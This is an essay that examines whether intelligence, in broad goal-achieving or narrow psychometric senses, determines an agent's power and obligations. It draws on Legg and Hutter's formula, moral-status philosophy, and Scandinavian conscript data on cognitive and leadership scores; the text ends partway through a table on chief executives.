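# Is Intelligence the Right Measure of an Agent's Power and Obligations?

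## What does it mean to measure power and obligation by intelligence?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals. They use "agent" to mean anything that acts for its own ends, such as a person, perhaps a company, or perhaps one day a machine. Many of these writers treat intelligence as the main source of an agent's power, and some think that great intelligence brings great duties. Critics answer that social skill, physical strength, a position of authority or other people's trust can matter as much as intelligence. Parts of the dispute are very old, and it draws on psychology, political theory and moral philosophy.

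Suppose a brilliant recluse solves mathematical problems that hardly anyone else can follow, and speaks to almost nobody. A political leader reasons no better than average, but millions of people do what she asks. A strong swimmer of ordinary intelligence stands on a river bank while a child drowns a few metres away. The leader has the most power in most matters, but for the next two minutes the swimmer has more power over whether the child lives. The swimmer also has the most urgent duty of the three, though the leader may owe more over a lifetime because so many lives depend on her decisions. The recluse is the most intelligent, but it is hard to see why he should rank first in power or duty.

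One might reply that the recluse could have power if he wanted it. In *Politics*, Aristotle tells of the philosopher Thales, whose neighbours took his poverty as proof that philosophy was useless. Thales foresaw a large olive harvest while it was still winter, put down deposits on the olive presses of Chios and Miletus, and at harvest time rented them out at whatever price he liked. The story is meant to show that philosophers can be rich but have other ambitions. But the scheme needed some money to start with, and press owners who kept their side of the bargain. Aristotle also describes a man in Sicily who bought up all the iron and made a profit of 200 per cent. Dionysius, the ruler of Syracuse, let him keep the money his cleverness had earned, but ended his business by ordering him out of the city.

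### The argument in two steps

A single-axis account ranks agents' power or obligations by one quantity, usually intelligence. Its simplest defence is a short argument:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more power it has.
2. The more power an agent has, the more it ought to do.
3. So the more intelligent an agent is, the more it ought to do.

Step 1 is common in writing about AI. The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* makes the usual argument that humans have more power than other animals because they are smarter, but it adds a second factor, that humans are also "better coordinated". Step 2 resembles the capacity principle in moral philosophy, which says that duties to help or to remedy fall on those best able to carry them out.

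Either step can be false while the other is true. If the recluse really is powerless, step 1 is false of him, but powerful people may still owe more than weak ones. Even if intelligence did bring power, step 2 could still be false, because many obligations have little to do with how much an agent can do. A man who has borrowed ten pounds owes ten pounds whether he is a clerk or a king. A parent has duties to her child that a far more powerful stranger does not.

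The argument has a further gap if its steps are only tendencies, as most claims about people are, because two positive correlations do not guarantee a third. Suppose we could score obligation as a number, and that power had a correlation of 0.5 with both intelligence and obligation. The correlation between intelligence and obligation could then lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If the first two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the third is positive. A defender of the argument therefore needs strict rules at both steps, very strong tendencies, or separate evidence for the conclusion.

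Another view ties obligation directly to intelligence, regardless of power. On this view, an agent that understands more has fewer excuses, because it sees more of what morality requires and foresees more of what its actions will cause. The recluse, who understands more than the leader, would then owe more even if he could do almost nothing. That sounds odd. His extra understanding seems to affect mostly whether others may fairly blame him, which is a different question from what he ought to do.

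### The terms

"Intelligence" has a broad and a narrow sense, and the first step of the argument makes a different kind of claim depending on which is meant. In the broad sense, intelligence is how well an agent achieves its goals across many environments. Legg and Hutter (2007) arrived at a definition of this kind in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* by identifying the features common to dozens of earlier definitions.

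The narrow sense comes from psychology. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a standard definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. Psychologists measure it with cognitive tests. Charles Spearman, an early researcher in the field, noticed from school grades that children who did well at one cognitive task tended to do well at others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains that he derived a single statistical factor, the general intelligence factor or *g*, from the variance that different tests share.

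In the broad sense, step 1 is close to true by definition, since attaining one's goals everywhere more or less amounts to having power. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls giving the broad definition in conversation and being told that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. In the narrow sense, step 1 is a factual claim that could turn out to be false.

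Social skill is the ability to understand, persuade, lead and cooperate with others. Physical capacity is what an agent can do with a body, or with machines it controls directly. An agent's capability profile lists its level on each of these abilities without adding them up. The recluse scores very high on reasoning and low on social skill, while the leader scores in the middle on reasoning and very high on social skill. Only the swimmer's physical capacity makes a difference to the child.

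Adding the levels up loses information unless they are closely correlated. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives the example of "strength", a useful shorthand for many physical abilities. If arm strength had no correlation with grip strength, and neither helped anyone win a fight, people could fairly drop the word. Spearman's finding supports a summary score for cognitive tests, but it does not by itself support a score that also includes social skill. The psychologist Ian Deary, quoted in Cave's *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), lists social adroitness, leadership and charisma among the things that intelligence tests do not measure. People have not always spoken as if there were one scale. Moore, in *A History of Intelligence with David Brydan*, recalls that the Georgians credited a person with "great genius" for a distinct subject or task, and Brydan,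 a historian, argues that this was quite different from the later idea of general intelligence.

Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one aims at, whatever that ability rests on. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a similar definition in *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), where he called a man's power his present means to obtain some future apparent good. He separated natural powers, such as unusual strength, prudence or eloquence, from instrumental powers, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people acquire through their natural powers or luck and then use to acquire more. He thought the greatest human power was the combined power of many people who have agreed to put it at the disposal of one person.

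Hobbes thought the recluse had little prospect of power. "The sciences are small power", he wrote, because hardly anyone can recognise scientific understanding without already having a good deal of it, so it attracts no following. He made an exception for useful arts such as fortification and building war engines, but observed that even there the public credits the craftsman and overlooks the mathematics behind the work.

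Positional power is the power an agent has because of office, ownership, legal rights or recognition by others. *Hobbes and the Question of Power* quotes an earlier work in which Hobbes lists "riches, place of authority, friendship or favour" among the powers that people acquire. Positional power is distinct from ability, because a leader who loses her office overnight may lose most of her power while her capability profile stays the same.

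### What an agent owes, and what others owe it

An agent's obligations are what it morally ought to do. An agent is morally responsible when it is appropriate to praise it, blame it or demand that it justify itself. Its moral status is how much its own interests count in the decisions of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it matters, to some degree, for its own sake. Full moral status, the highest degree on most views, mainly brings a very strong presumption against killing or harming the being. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and to treat it fairly.

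Moral status, obligation and responsibility do not always go together, even in ordinary cases. A newborn has moral status, and most people would say full moral status, but it has no obligations and nobody can sensibly blame it for anything. An honest mistake can separate obligation from responsibility. Suppose the swimmer hears the child's shouts and takes them for play, as any sensible person on that bank would have done. Many people would say that he ought to have gone in but is not to blame for staying out. Others hold that what someone ought to do depends on the evidence he has, so they would deny that he had the duty. But before blaming him, they too would want to know what he could have known.

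The most important confusion about intelligence is between obligation and moral status. People can easily slide from "this being is far cleverer than we are" to "this being matters more than we do", and then to conclusions about what it must do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) defines a super-patient as a being with superhuman moral status, and a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. According to the paper, the philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that the weight of an interest should depend on the status of whoever has it. If he is right, a super-patient's pain would count for more than an equal pain in a human. Others hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it.

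Both terms concern what others owe such a being and leave open what it owes them. On one way of reckoning, a being that is owed more can owe less. Suppose a super-patient's interests count ten times as much as a human's, and that a rescuer would lose one unit of well-being to spare a human the loss of five. A human rescuer should go ahead, because five is more than one. A super-patient's loss would be weighted at ten, which is more than five, so it would have no duty to rescue if such duties depended on that comparison alone. Someone who infers higher status from higher intelligence may therefore have a reason to ask less of the more intelligent being.

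An agent's claims on others don't reliably follow its intelligence either. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which a digital mind might get more well-being than a human from the same resources, and several have no obvious link with how well the mind reasons. Digital minds might need few resources to run and be quick to copy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, that would be a strong argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a mind could even do well by having desires that are easy to satisfy, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist.

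In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers three ways in which a being might have higher moral status than a human. It might have much more of something that already counts, such as the capacity for pleasure or for reasoning. It might have some capacity that humans cannot conceive of, as sea turtles cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. Or it might be impossible to count. A being that splits into a hundred copies and later merges them again is not clearly one person or a hundred.

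He also gives the best reason to doubt that greater reasoning ability brings higher moral status. People do not normally think that more rational humans deserve more moral consideration than less rational ones. Plausibly, everyone above some threshold of rationality has equal standing. If so, a superhuman reasoner would be the moral equal of an ordinary person, unless its advantage were so large that it was a difference in kind, or its richer interests deserved more weight in practice despite its equal formal status.

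If moral status instead rose with intelligence on a sliding scale, the more intelligent would have a stronger right not to be killed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Thresholds avoid this problem, but cognitive capacities come in degrees, so *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that anyone who draws a line must justify where it falls as well as which capacity it measures. Any threshold that depends on sophisticated reasoning will also leave some human beings with severe cognitive disabilities below it. Some philosophers respond by basing full status on membership of the human species, one of several replies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reviews. These arguments about status don't establish how much an intelligent being is obliged to do.

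### Rank by reason

Judging people's standing by their reason goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. Aristotle used the idea to defend the social order of his time. He held that a slave "by nature" shares in reason enough to follow it but not to have it. The slave has no faculty of deliberation, a woman has one "without authority", and a child has one that is still immature. He also concluded that each needs as much virtue as his or her function requires, and that the ruler needs moral virtue "in perfection". Aristotle therefore used reason to determine who commanded, who counted as property and how much virtue each person had to show. But he insisted that ruler and subject differ in kind and not merely in amount, so his view fits poorly with a single continuous scale.

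According to Cave, this outlook was far from dominant for most of the next two thousand years, when Europeans justified rule by birth or divine right and prized piety over mental ability. It came back in the seventeenth century, partly because colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. They judged the peoples they conquered mentally inferior and therefore unfit to govern themselves. Some presented taking their lands as a duty, which Rudyard Kipling called "the white man's burden". On this argument, the colonizers' claimed superior intelligence obliged them to rule, which left the conquered very little standing to object.

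Intelligence testing inherited some of this. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank races by intelligence. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about stricter immigration laws. Cave says such uses do not discredit the whole science of measuring mental ability, and he takes no side on whether general intelligence is real. An essay in The New Atlantis adds that belief in *g* has long been associated with scales of human worth but has no logical link to them. To draw their conclusions from test scores, eugenicists also had to assume that people with low scores are worth less, and test results cannot show whether that is true.

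## If intelligence means achieving goals, does it include social skill by definition?

When AI researchers call a machine intelligent, most of them mean broadly that it can achieve goals, and rarely that it would do well on a test for army recruits. In this broad sense, the political leader may be more intelligent than her average reasoning suggests, because she achieves so many of her goals. Her social skill would then be part of her intelligence, so critics who object that social skill matters too would be naming something the definition already includes.

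### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their verbal definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent, which in this framework is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. The best policy with fair coins is to guess "one" every time, but a good player will eventually notice if the coins are biased and may change the guess.

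V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment. The formula covers only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. (The coin game would have to shrink its prizes as it went on.)

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a twenty-bit description about one in a million. Infinitely many environments cannot all count equally, and Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Σ means adding up the weighted results over every such environment that a computer could simulate. The total, Υ (the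 Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

A single success counts for little on this measure. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, except in the thirteenth round, when saying yes gets him shot. A sensible player, unaware of this, will be saying yes every time by then. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and live. But the score adds up results from all environments, and few contain such a trap, so the dim player's luck does not make him intelligent.

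Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence includes social skill. They treat intelligence as the effect of an agent's capacities, whatever those are, so their formula has no terms for reasoning, memory or charm. An environment may contain other people, and an agent that can win them over will collect more reward there.

However, the weights make social skill count for little. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has a very low score because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight. A program describing a roomful of voters would be vastly longer than the rules of chess, so its weight would be even smaller. Someone who was only good at persuading voters would therefore score no higher than Deep Blue. An agent that could learn almost anything would score well and would presumably learn to deal with people too, but most of its score would come from other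 tasks.

### What a single number hides

A hypothetical example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments: a number puzzle with weight 1/2, a negotiation with weight 1/4 and an election campaign with weight 1/8. No three-bit program could describe an election, but the arithmetic works the same way. Agent A is excellent at puzzles and poor at campaigning. Agent B is middling at puzzles and excellent with people.

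| Agent | Puzzle | Negotiation | Campaign | Total | Total with weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

With the original weights, A scores slightly higher than B. If the puzzle's weight is 1/8 and the campaign's is 1/2, B scores more than twice as high as A, though neither agent has changed. The total also hides an agent's capability profile. A third agent with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 would have the same total as A, 0.60, but would be three times as good at campaigning, so the totals are a poor guide for choosing a campaign manager.

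The real weights depend on a choice of computer, though a defender might argue that they follow from how complex each environment is and so are not a matter of taste. The formula measures complexity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the computer that runs it, so the formula needs a fixed "reference machine". Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine could change how agents rank against each other, even though it adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

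Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a bad choice of reference machine can ruin the ranking. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. But another machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0, while the best agents score close to 1. On yet another machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective".

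These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that people should regard them as unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a machine natural, and they describe one serious attempt as remarkable but unsuccessful. One could require that the chosen machine easily simulate some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. Hutter deserves credit for helping to prove all this about his own measure.

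The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to favouring simple environments. They welcome linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Their examples of complexity include the families, firms and nations that people form, where social skill is especially useful. If they are right, the low weight on dealing with people is a choice made by the measure's designers and is weak evidence of how much social skill matters.

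Researchers still use a single scale despite these objections. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, places machine intelligence on a continuum that runs past human level towards a theoretical endpoint called Universal AI. It describes superintelligence as a system more intelligent and capable than large organisations of humans. This comparison fits awkwardly with a single scale, because an organisation's abilities depend on how well its members work together as well as on how well each of them thinks.

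### Charisma and the kidneys

Most people who use the broad sense want to stop critics from picturing the wrong thing, and do not care about reference machines. In *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that people hear "intelligence" and think of a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. They then say that professional success takes more than intelligence, "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain". They also say that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that guns are a product of intelligence. Yudkowsky's model of intelligence is a human being, an animal without claws or armour that has left footprints on the Moon.

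Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that nerds do not run the world. But they use "intelligence" to mean the property that separates humans from mice, which they say has nothing to do with the difference between nerds and jocks. Their definition covers an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears, and even a soldier's skill in aiming a rifle.

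This is a good answer to critics who mistakenly assume that a machine could be clever but never charming, because thinking doesn't produce charm. Brains do produce charm, or at least a large part of it, and there is no obvious reason why a computer could not. But showing that a machine could have social skill does not show that a more intelligent machine would have more of it.

If aiming a rifle counts as intelligence because the brain controls the arm, then a swimmer's stroke should count too, and intelligence starts to cover most of what animals do on purpose. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, judges definitions by four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed. A good definition should be exact, simple, fruitful for science and reasonably close to ordinary use. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres,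 which fails the last test.

Chen also expects "intelligent" to mean the same thing in "this AI is more intelligent than that one" and in "she is more intelligent than he is". The comparison with mice does not meet that standard, because Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately set aside the differences between people. That choice is legitimate, but it means that individual geniuses, whether powerful or powerless, are not evidence for or against their claim.

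### The Stalin objection

In *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026), Patel argues that if intelligence means achieving goals, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, which hardly anyone believes. One could instead define intelligence as the ability to handle abstract concepts, but then, as Patel observes, physicists don't run the world. He attributes power mainly to authority and trust.

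Some of Patel's readers replied that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. They asked whether anyone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Donald Trump would be more effective with ten extra IQ points. Another reader thought he would be less effective, because he would pause to think. The argument that intelligence contributes to power is sensible, but it is about IQ, so readers who make it have given up the definition that Patel was attacking.

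Another reply was that intelligence is a capability, whereas achieving your goals is an outcome. This weakens the objection somewhat. Stalin's career was one run in one environment, and it may have owed a good deal to luck. Legg and Hutter's formula measures how well an agent would do across all environments, and a Stalin who arrived penniless in a country where nobody spoke his languages might have achieved very little. But power is also a capability, which a ruler has even when not using it. So broad intelligence and power are still nearly as hard to tell apart when we compare them as capabilities.

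The most substantial reply to Patel's essay came from a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader wrote that a genius physicist may be an idiot about social matters, while Trump has authority but little sense of what physics and technology would allow him to do with it. An AI might combine the physicist's abstract understanding with the politician's feel for people, and thousands of copies of it might then cooperate towards the same goals. This is a serious worry, but it does not depend on the broad definition of intelligence, because it treats abstract and social understanding as separate abilities that people seldom have together in full measure.

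Step 1, the claim that more intelligent agents have more power, is therefore nearly empty if "intelligent" is meant in the broad sense and open to refutation if it is meant in the narrow sense. The broad version still has a little content because one agent can do better than another across all possible environments but worse in the one they are actually in. For example, agent A has a higher total than agent B but would lose the election.

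People may argue for the claim using one sense of "intelligence" and then apply it using the other. For example, someone might notice that AI systems keep getting better at mathematics and coding, agree that this makes them more intelligent, and conclude that they must be gaining power of every kind. Patel makes this complaint about much of the discussion of AI, since he thinks success at tasks like coding is not strongly correlated with power. Carnap found a similar confusion over the word "probability". Chen recounts that scholars were using it for both the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that Carnap gave each meaning its own name. It would help to give the two senses of "intelligence" separate names too.

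### Two repairs

One way to save the broad sense is to compare agents with equal bodies and equal resources. If the recluse and the leader had the same health, money and office, any lasting difference in what they achieved should come from their minds. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had something similar in mind when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition Legg and Hutter quote. Their formula builds in this equality by scoring every agent in the same environments with the same possible actions. A secret police force would be part of the environment, so having one could not raise Stalin's score above anyone else's.

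The repair counts social skill as intelligence and excludes office and muscle, which seems about right. But it does not settle which resources the leader and the recluse should both have. The leader will do better if each has a parliament to lead, and the recluse will do better if each has a blackboard and a year of silence, so choosing the resources raises the problem of the weights again. It is also unclear what counts as a resource. The leader's reputation is one, but she earned it with her social skill. If the recluse is given the same reputation, he benefits from an ability he lacks, and if he is not, their resources are unequal.

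Even where the comparison works, it supports step 1 only with the qualification "other things being equal". Intelligence then means whatever explains the remaining difference in success, so it explains that difference by definition. This leaves open the more interesting question of how much of the real variation in power comes from minds and how much from the bodies and resources that the comparison held equal.

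Rob Bensinger of MIRI takes a different approach in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Davis had criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bensinger replies that this overstates Bostrom's view, and adds that the claim would be trivial if "intelligence" meant a specific kind of power. He is still content to use the word that way, for the kind of power that does not depend on an agent's physical strength or on the particular features of its environment.

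This excludes the swimmer's strong arms. Social skill apparently still counts, because Bensinger cites Bostrom's list of important cognitive abilities, which includes social manipulation, strategy, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

But social skill may not pass the second half of the test, because it depends on a particular feature of the environment, an audience. A speech that rouses one crowd will bore or insult another. A leader who speaks only Portuguese will struggle to charm a room in Helsinki, and charm has no effect on a river that has swept away a child. The recluse, alone on an island with no audience, could still work out how to catch fish.

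But if that disqualifies social skill, it may disqualify reasoning too. A chemist needs a laboratory, and Bensinger himself remarks that when a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, an AI may be limited more by the resources to build one than by its speed of thought. No ability works everywhere, so on a strict reading of his definition, no ability would count as intelligence.

On a looser reading, whether a social skill counts as intelligence depends on how wide a range of surroundings it works in. The ability to read strangers, find out what they want and learn how to talk to them would help among almost any people. That ability can fairly be called intelligence in Bensinger's sense, but a familiar accent or a famous family name can't, because it helps only among people who care about such things. A famous name is also closer to positional power than to skill.

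Bensinger does not think having a single scale matters much. He agrees with Bostrom that a profile of many cognitive abilities could replace it, and he sees no obvious reason to expect machines to have a single number as informative as *g* is for people. He quotes Bostrom's example of a machine with an IQ of 6,455. Nobody would know what it could do, because it might be a bundle of special tricks for solving test questions.

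Still, Bensinger defends the use of vague words. He imagines a Sumerian merchant, soon after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will raise "society's knowledge level" faster and faster. The quantity is crude, but the forecast is much better than none. That seems right, but the merchant's forecast could have been wrong. If "intelligence" is used in the broad sense, as the name of a kind of power, there is very little room for error in predicting that power will rise with intelligence.

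### Abilities that share a brain

None of this shows that reasoning and charisma are separate abilities, and describing both as things the brain does can make them sound like one. Yudkowsky and Soares do not quite say they are one ability. They mention "two powers" that nerds and pop stars may have in different proportions. But they also refer to "the whole package", and in 2007 Yudkowsky wrote that "one trick" had cured smallpox, built airplanes and tamed fire.

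Two abilities can both depend on the brain and still be separate. A laptop can run a chess program and a spelling checker on the same chip, and improving one doesn't improve the other. The brain also controls breathing, but that doesn't make breathing a social skill. A stroke can leave someone unable to speak fluently but still able to find their way home.

Better evidence would be that people who have more of one ability also tend to have more of the other, as Spearman found for cognitive tests. Even then, the two could still be partly separate. Legg and Hutter describe a popular view on which human abilities form a hierarchy, with *g* at the top and more specialised abilities below it, so that a person may have both a high *g* and an especially fine musical sense. The psychologist Howard Gardner goes further and counts interpersonal intelligence as one of several distinct intelligences,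 though Legg and Hutter were unsure how much lasting influence his theory would have among professionals. The location of these abilities does not help decide between the two views.

Comparing humans with mice can make reasoning and social skill look more closely linked than they are among humans. Suppose every mouse scores 1 for both, while humans score between 90 and 110 on each, with no connection between a person's two scores. In a sample that was half mice and half humans, the correlation between reasoning and social skill would be close to 1. Among the humans alone it would be zero. So humans might well surpass mice in both abilities together, and we would still not know whether the cleverest person in a group is likely to be the most persuasive, or whether a machine that improves at reasoning will improve at persuasion.

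*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) raises a similar doubt about language models. It argues that intelligence benchmarks fail to predict which models people prefer and which do best on real-world tasks. It attributes this partly to the assumption that intelligence is a real, general capacity that a system needs to solve a wide range of problems. The paper proposes measuring generality instead, which does not require that assumption. A system could be general because it has one powerful ability or many separate ones. If people care about social skill, they will have to test for it directly.

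## Do the most intelligent people hold the most power?

If "intelligence" means what cognitive tests measure, researchers can check whether it brings power. In the broad sense, in which Stalin might count as a genius, there is little to check. Researchers need test scores from many people who have no power yet, and a record of who gets it later. Sweden and Finland have both, because for decades their armies tested most young men at about 18, and the scores can now be matched to tax returns, company registers and election results. The armies also assessed personality, so researchers can compare reasoning with something close to social skill.

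### Is social skill separate from *g*?

Comparing intelligence with social skill is only useful if social skill is more than general intelligence (*g*) applied to people. Psychologists have tested this using ability tests of emotional intelligence, which include tasks such as naming the emotion in a photographed face. Questionnaires are less useful because they mostly measure how charming people think they are. Scores on the ability tests tend to correlate with cognitive scores at about 0.3, so people who reason well are somewhat better at reading emotions, but the overlap is modest. The tests are a limited guide to social skill, though, because naming an emotion in a photograph is very different from getting a room full of strangers to follow you.

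Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, came closer to measuring how well people work with others. They tested people individually, then assigned each of them at random to several teams, so nobody could look good by picking strong teammates. They used the individual scores to predict how well each team would do, and some people's teams consistently did better than predicted. These "team players" scored higher than others on a test of reading emotions, but their IQs were no higher. When Weidmann and Deming combined the two social measures into one, a higher score improved a team's performance about as much as a higher IQ did. Still, helping a team reach its goals is different from getting others to serve your own, which powerful people often need to do.

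The evidence about whole groups is more disputed. Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave varied tasks to 699 people working in small groups. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, much as Spearman had found for individuals. This general factor in group performance was only weakly related to the members' intelligence, and more strongly related to how well they read emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking. But Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three similar studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from turn-taking. It would be unwise to rely much on the group factor until researchers can explain why these results differ.

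Swedish army records cover far more people. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) uses two scores from these records, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The cognitive score comes from a written test of problem solving and of verbal, spatial, numerical and technical ability. For the leadership score, a psychologist interviews each man and rates his social maturity, psychological energy, intensity and emotional stability. The two scores have a correlation of 0.34. If they follow a normal distribution, more than a third of men with an IQ of 115 are below average in leadership.

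The correlation of 0.34 is rough. The psychologists saw each man's cognitive score before they interviewed him, which may have raised the correlation. But the army gave leadership interviews only to men who scored 5 or more on the cognitive test, and leaving out low scorers usually lowers a correlation. The leadership score also mixes social skill with perseverance and calmness under stress, so it imperfectly measures how well a man deals with other people.

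Averages for different occupations give further evidence that the scores measure different things. Dal Bó and colleagues report these for Swedish men in 2011:

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
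| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Academic economists have a higher average cognitive score than the heads of large companies, but their average leadership score is almost a point lower, barely above that of municipal councillors. This pattern would be hard to explain if leadership were only a form of intelligence.

The Finnish army gave its personality test to all conscripts, including those with low cognitive scores. In *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection*, Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues (2022) report that men who later earned graduate degrees in natural science or mathematics averaged 27.5 out of 40 in arithmetic as conscripts, against 20.1 for the general population. They were about as sociable as other men, averaging 20.8 out of 33 against 20.5. The sociability score measures fondness for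 company, which isn't the same as skill with people, but someone who avoids company will have fewer chances to practise that skill.

### The best-paid men

Earnings are the easiest outcome to study because the tax authorities record them for everyone. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared Swedish men's cognitive scores with their later wages, using a sample of 59,387 men according to Big Think. Across most of the wage range, better-paid men had clearly higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, however, the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of about 115. The best-paid 1 per cent scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay, although they earned twice as much on average as the next 2 per cent or so, according to Linköping University, where Keuschnigg works.

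Luck could produce this pattern. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model that Denrell and Liu published in 2012. In the model, simulated people with different levels of skill succeed or fail in a long series of trials, and each success makes the next more likely, as when a first good job leads to a better one. Very skilled people succeed in most of their trials anyway, so early luck can't add much to their record. Moderately skilled people gain more from it, and there are many more of them. When the effect of past success is strong enough, the people with the best records are less skilled on average than those with slightly worse records.

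But the Swedish plateau may not be typical. In *IQ matters more at the very top*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Cowen (2024) quotes a study by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö of more than 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. The best-paid 1 per cent scored about one standard deviation higher than men in the middle of the earnings range, and average scores rose most steeply near the top. Some high scorers earned very little, but almost no top earners had the lowest scores. In *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, Terviö found a similar curve in Finland for non-cognitive ability.

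The steep rise at the top of the Finnish and Norwegian curves is roughly what an ordinary correlation between earnings and ability would produce. Earnings percentiles are close together in the middle of a bell curve and farther apart at its ends, so moving up one percentile means a larger increase in earnings near the top. If earnings (on a suitable scale) and ability were both normally distributed and their correlation were the same throughout, moving from the 99th percentile of earnings to the 100th would raise average ability about twice as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th. The Swedish plateau, by contrast, needs a special explanation.

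Chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a normal rise in ability among the best-paid Swedish men. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023) points out that the top 1 per cent contained only about 590 men, but an average over that many is accurate to within about 0.1 standard deviations. It also notes that some of the men had not yet reached their peak earnings, which is a better reason to doubt the result. Whichever curve is right, average ability among the best-paid 1 per cent seems to be around one standard deviation above the middle in all three countries. About one person in six scores at least that high, so this level of ability is not rare.

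### Chief executives

A high wage doesn't always bring much power over others. A surgeon may earn a great deal but command only an operating theatre, while a chief executive can direct the work of thousands of people. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015) followed 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some time between 2004 and 2010. The table shows the percentage of all the men whom the median chief executive surpassed at about age 18. Small companies had assets below 100 million kronor (about $12 million), and large ones had more than 10 billion kronor.

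| Median chief executive | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability | Height | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | 66% | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Large company | 83% | 92% | 74% | 95% |

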